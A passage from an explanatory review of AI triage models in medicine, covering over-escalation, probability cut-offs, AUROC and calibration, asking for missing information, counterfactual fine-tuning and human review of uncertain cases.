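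In at least one of their examples, the patient's history was hardly needed to recognize the urgency. A 28-year-old with epilepsy was drowsy and confused. The simulation treated those symptoms alone as low urgency, but ESI treats new confusion as a reason for level 2.

With so many patients escalated, high-priority and critical patients waited longer. The full system, which also looked for patients getting worse while they waited, increased the number of high-priority patients from 36 to about 178. Their average wait was 52 minutes, compared with about one minute for the 36 under fixed rules. Critical patients waited 7.5 minutes instead of 0.9, but this group included about 12 people whose danger the fixed rules had overlooked. These runs used a program that imitated Claude's decisions. If the escalations were right, the hospital needs more doctors, but if many were needless, urgent patients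 were waiting behind people who could have waited longer, as in a queue where too many people write "urgent".

*Structured Clinical Memory as Context for Probabilistic Decision Models* (2026) also tested added history, but its test was too small to be conclusive. One version was right and the other wrong on only 6 of the 120 questions.

### Probabilities for each triage level

Jev and other *decision models* return probabilities, so a clinic can set two cut-offs for the chance of an emergency. The system sends the patient to hospital if the probability is above the upper cut-off, rules out an emergency if it is below the lower one, and asks more questions or calls a clinician if it is in between.

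Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 of these models in November 2026. The best results were 72.1% correct on 233 synthetic cases and 56.1% agreement with an existing triage algorithm on 10,000 real ones. The 56.1% figure doesn't measure accuracy, because the algorithm can also be wrong.

The models were better at recognising emergencies early, from the patient's age and sex, chief complaint, risk factors and answers about warning signs. The best one reached an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.87. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-emergency, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a model scores two emergencies 0.9 and 0.4 and three non-emergencies 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, it orders five of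 the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

A system can't improve its AUROC by being equally more cautious about every case, because adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged. But AUROC doesn't show how many emergencies a system misses at the cut-off a clinic uses, a limit Ashour also stresses.

With a 5% error margin, the best model could decide whether a case was an emergency for about half of users. Bontrup concludes that decision models could shorten symptom assessments but should not replace triage software. A clinic would also need a separate limit on missed emergencies. If 40 of 1,000 users had emergencies, a model that never reported one would be wrong only 4% of the time, which is within the 5% margin.

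The probabilities also need to be *calibrated*, meaning that answers given a probability of 70% should be right about 70% of the time. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou et al., 2026) tested Jev at 135 points in 62 cases. The probability of its chosen answer differed from its accuracy by about 23 percentage points on average. A baseline that always returned the same probabilities, regardless of the patient, was off by only one point, so good calibration is useful only in a model that also tells patients apart.

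Some decision models return a separate confidence score. Delaunay (2026) audited seven open models in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* and found that this score only rescales the top probability, so it adds no information. If an alarmed tone raises that probability, it also raises the confidence score, and the case may never reach the person meant to check it.

### Asking before deciding

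When a fact is missing, the best response may be to ask for it. You et al. gave Jev four choices at each of 135 points: self-care, ordinary care, urgent care or asking for more information. Asking was the right choice at 37 points. They then tried a separate yes-or-no question about whether the information was sufficient.

| Method | Asked when needed (of 37) | Asked needlessly (of 98) |
|---|---|---|
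| One of four choices | 3 | 1 |
| Separate question | 36 | 54 |
| Separate question, stricter cut-off | 26 | 15 |
| Always ask | 37 | 98 |

With the separate question, Jev moved much of the way towards asking everybody, so the first column alone makes the result look better than it was. The stricter cut-off is more impressive because Jev then asked a question in 70% of the cases that needed one and only 15% of the rest. Of the four general models tested on the original choices, GPT Sol did best, with 10 of 37.

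This experiment measured whether a model detected that something was missing, but not whether it would produce the right question or use the reply properly. *PatientAgentBench* does not provide that evidence, because it compared different assistants instead of the same assistant with and without added questions. Needless questions can also be a burden, particularly for a patient who is already short of breath.

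### Training on paired cases

Fine-tuning on *counterfactual pairs* is meant to remove the shortcut from the model. Developers write a calm and an alarmed version of each training case and give both the same label. They also add pairs in which a change to one fact changes the label, so that the model learns to use the facts instead of tone.

In the regression from the first section, these pairs remove the correlation between cue and severity from the training data, so the weight on the cue becomes zero. If tone does carry information about severity, a clinic would have to accept slightly worse estimates overall in return for not penalising people who understate their illness.

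No published trial appears to have measured this in triage. Experts would need to check the pairs the same way they check those in an audit, and the model might still react to cues that the pairs don't cover.

Ordinary fine-tuning is no substitute. Both medically trained models that Singh and colleagues tested were less accurate on patients' voices, as were the other models. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) compared a fine-tuned model with a simple word-based one on emergency complaints written by GPT-4. The fine-tuned model was more accurate overall, at 96.4% against 81.0%, but it found only 59.4% of urgent patients, while the simple model found 87.3%. Its overall accuracy was higher mainly because most patients were not urgent.

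### Human review

Cheng (2026) reports in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* that Taylor and colleagues studied an AI triage tool in a working emergency department. Nurses with the tool identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. Unlike staff reading an inbox, these nurses could see the patients.

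When people cannot check every case, they often check only the ones the model is least sure about. *Osler* (2026), which tested open medical decision models, found that setting aside the least certain fifth of items left accuracy at 98.2% on clinical documents but only 82.8% on hospital records. Setting aside the least certain half of the hospital records raised accuracy on the rest to 90.3%, so about one in ten of the model's most confident answers was still wrong.

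*DoC* (2026) shows the same weakness in a model that had learned when to postpone a diagnosis during conversations with ambulance crews. When it postponed, its diagnosis would have been wrong 82.9% of the time, so it rarely sent a reviewer a case unnecessarily. But it postponed only 34.7% of the diagnoses it would have got wrong, compared with 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 22.9% for GPT-6 Sol.

Reviewing individual facts is also more work than it first appears. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026) had models answer 25 questions about each report. Accuracy reached 99.3% when a person checked the 40% of answers that fell below a set probability. But at least 89% of reports contained one of these answers, so the reviewer would have had to open nearly every report.

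Wong and Wong propose a different arrangement, which they have not yet tried in practice. A nurse triages each patient as usual while the model reads the note. The model raises an alert only if its category suggests that the nurse has underestimated the patient's urgency, and a senior nurse then decides. This could catch an error that the model would make confidently if it triaged alone, because the nurse judges the patient separately. It fails when the same words mislead both the nurse and the model, and it saves no work at triage. Most service desks would also have to start paying someone to judge each ticket independently, which is the work they wanted the model to do.
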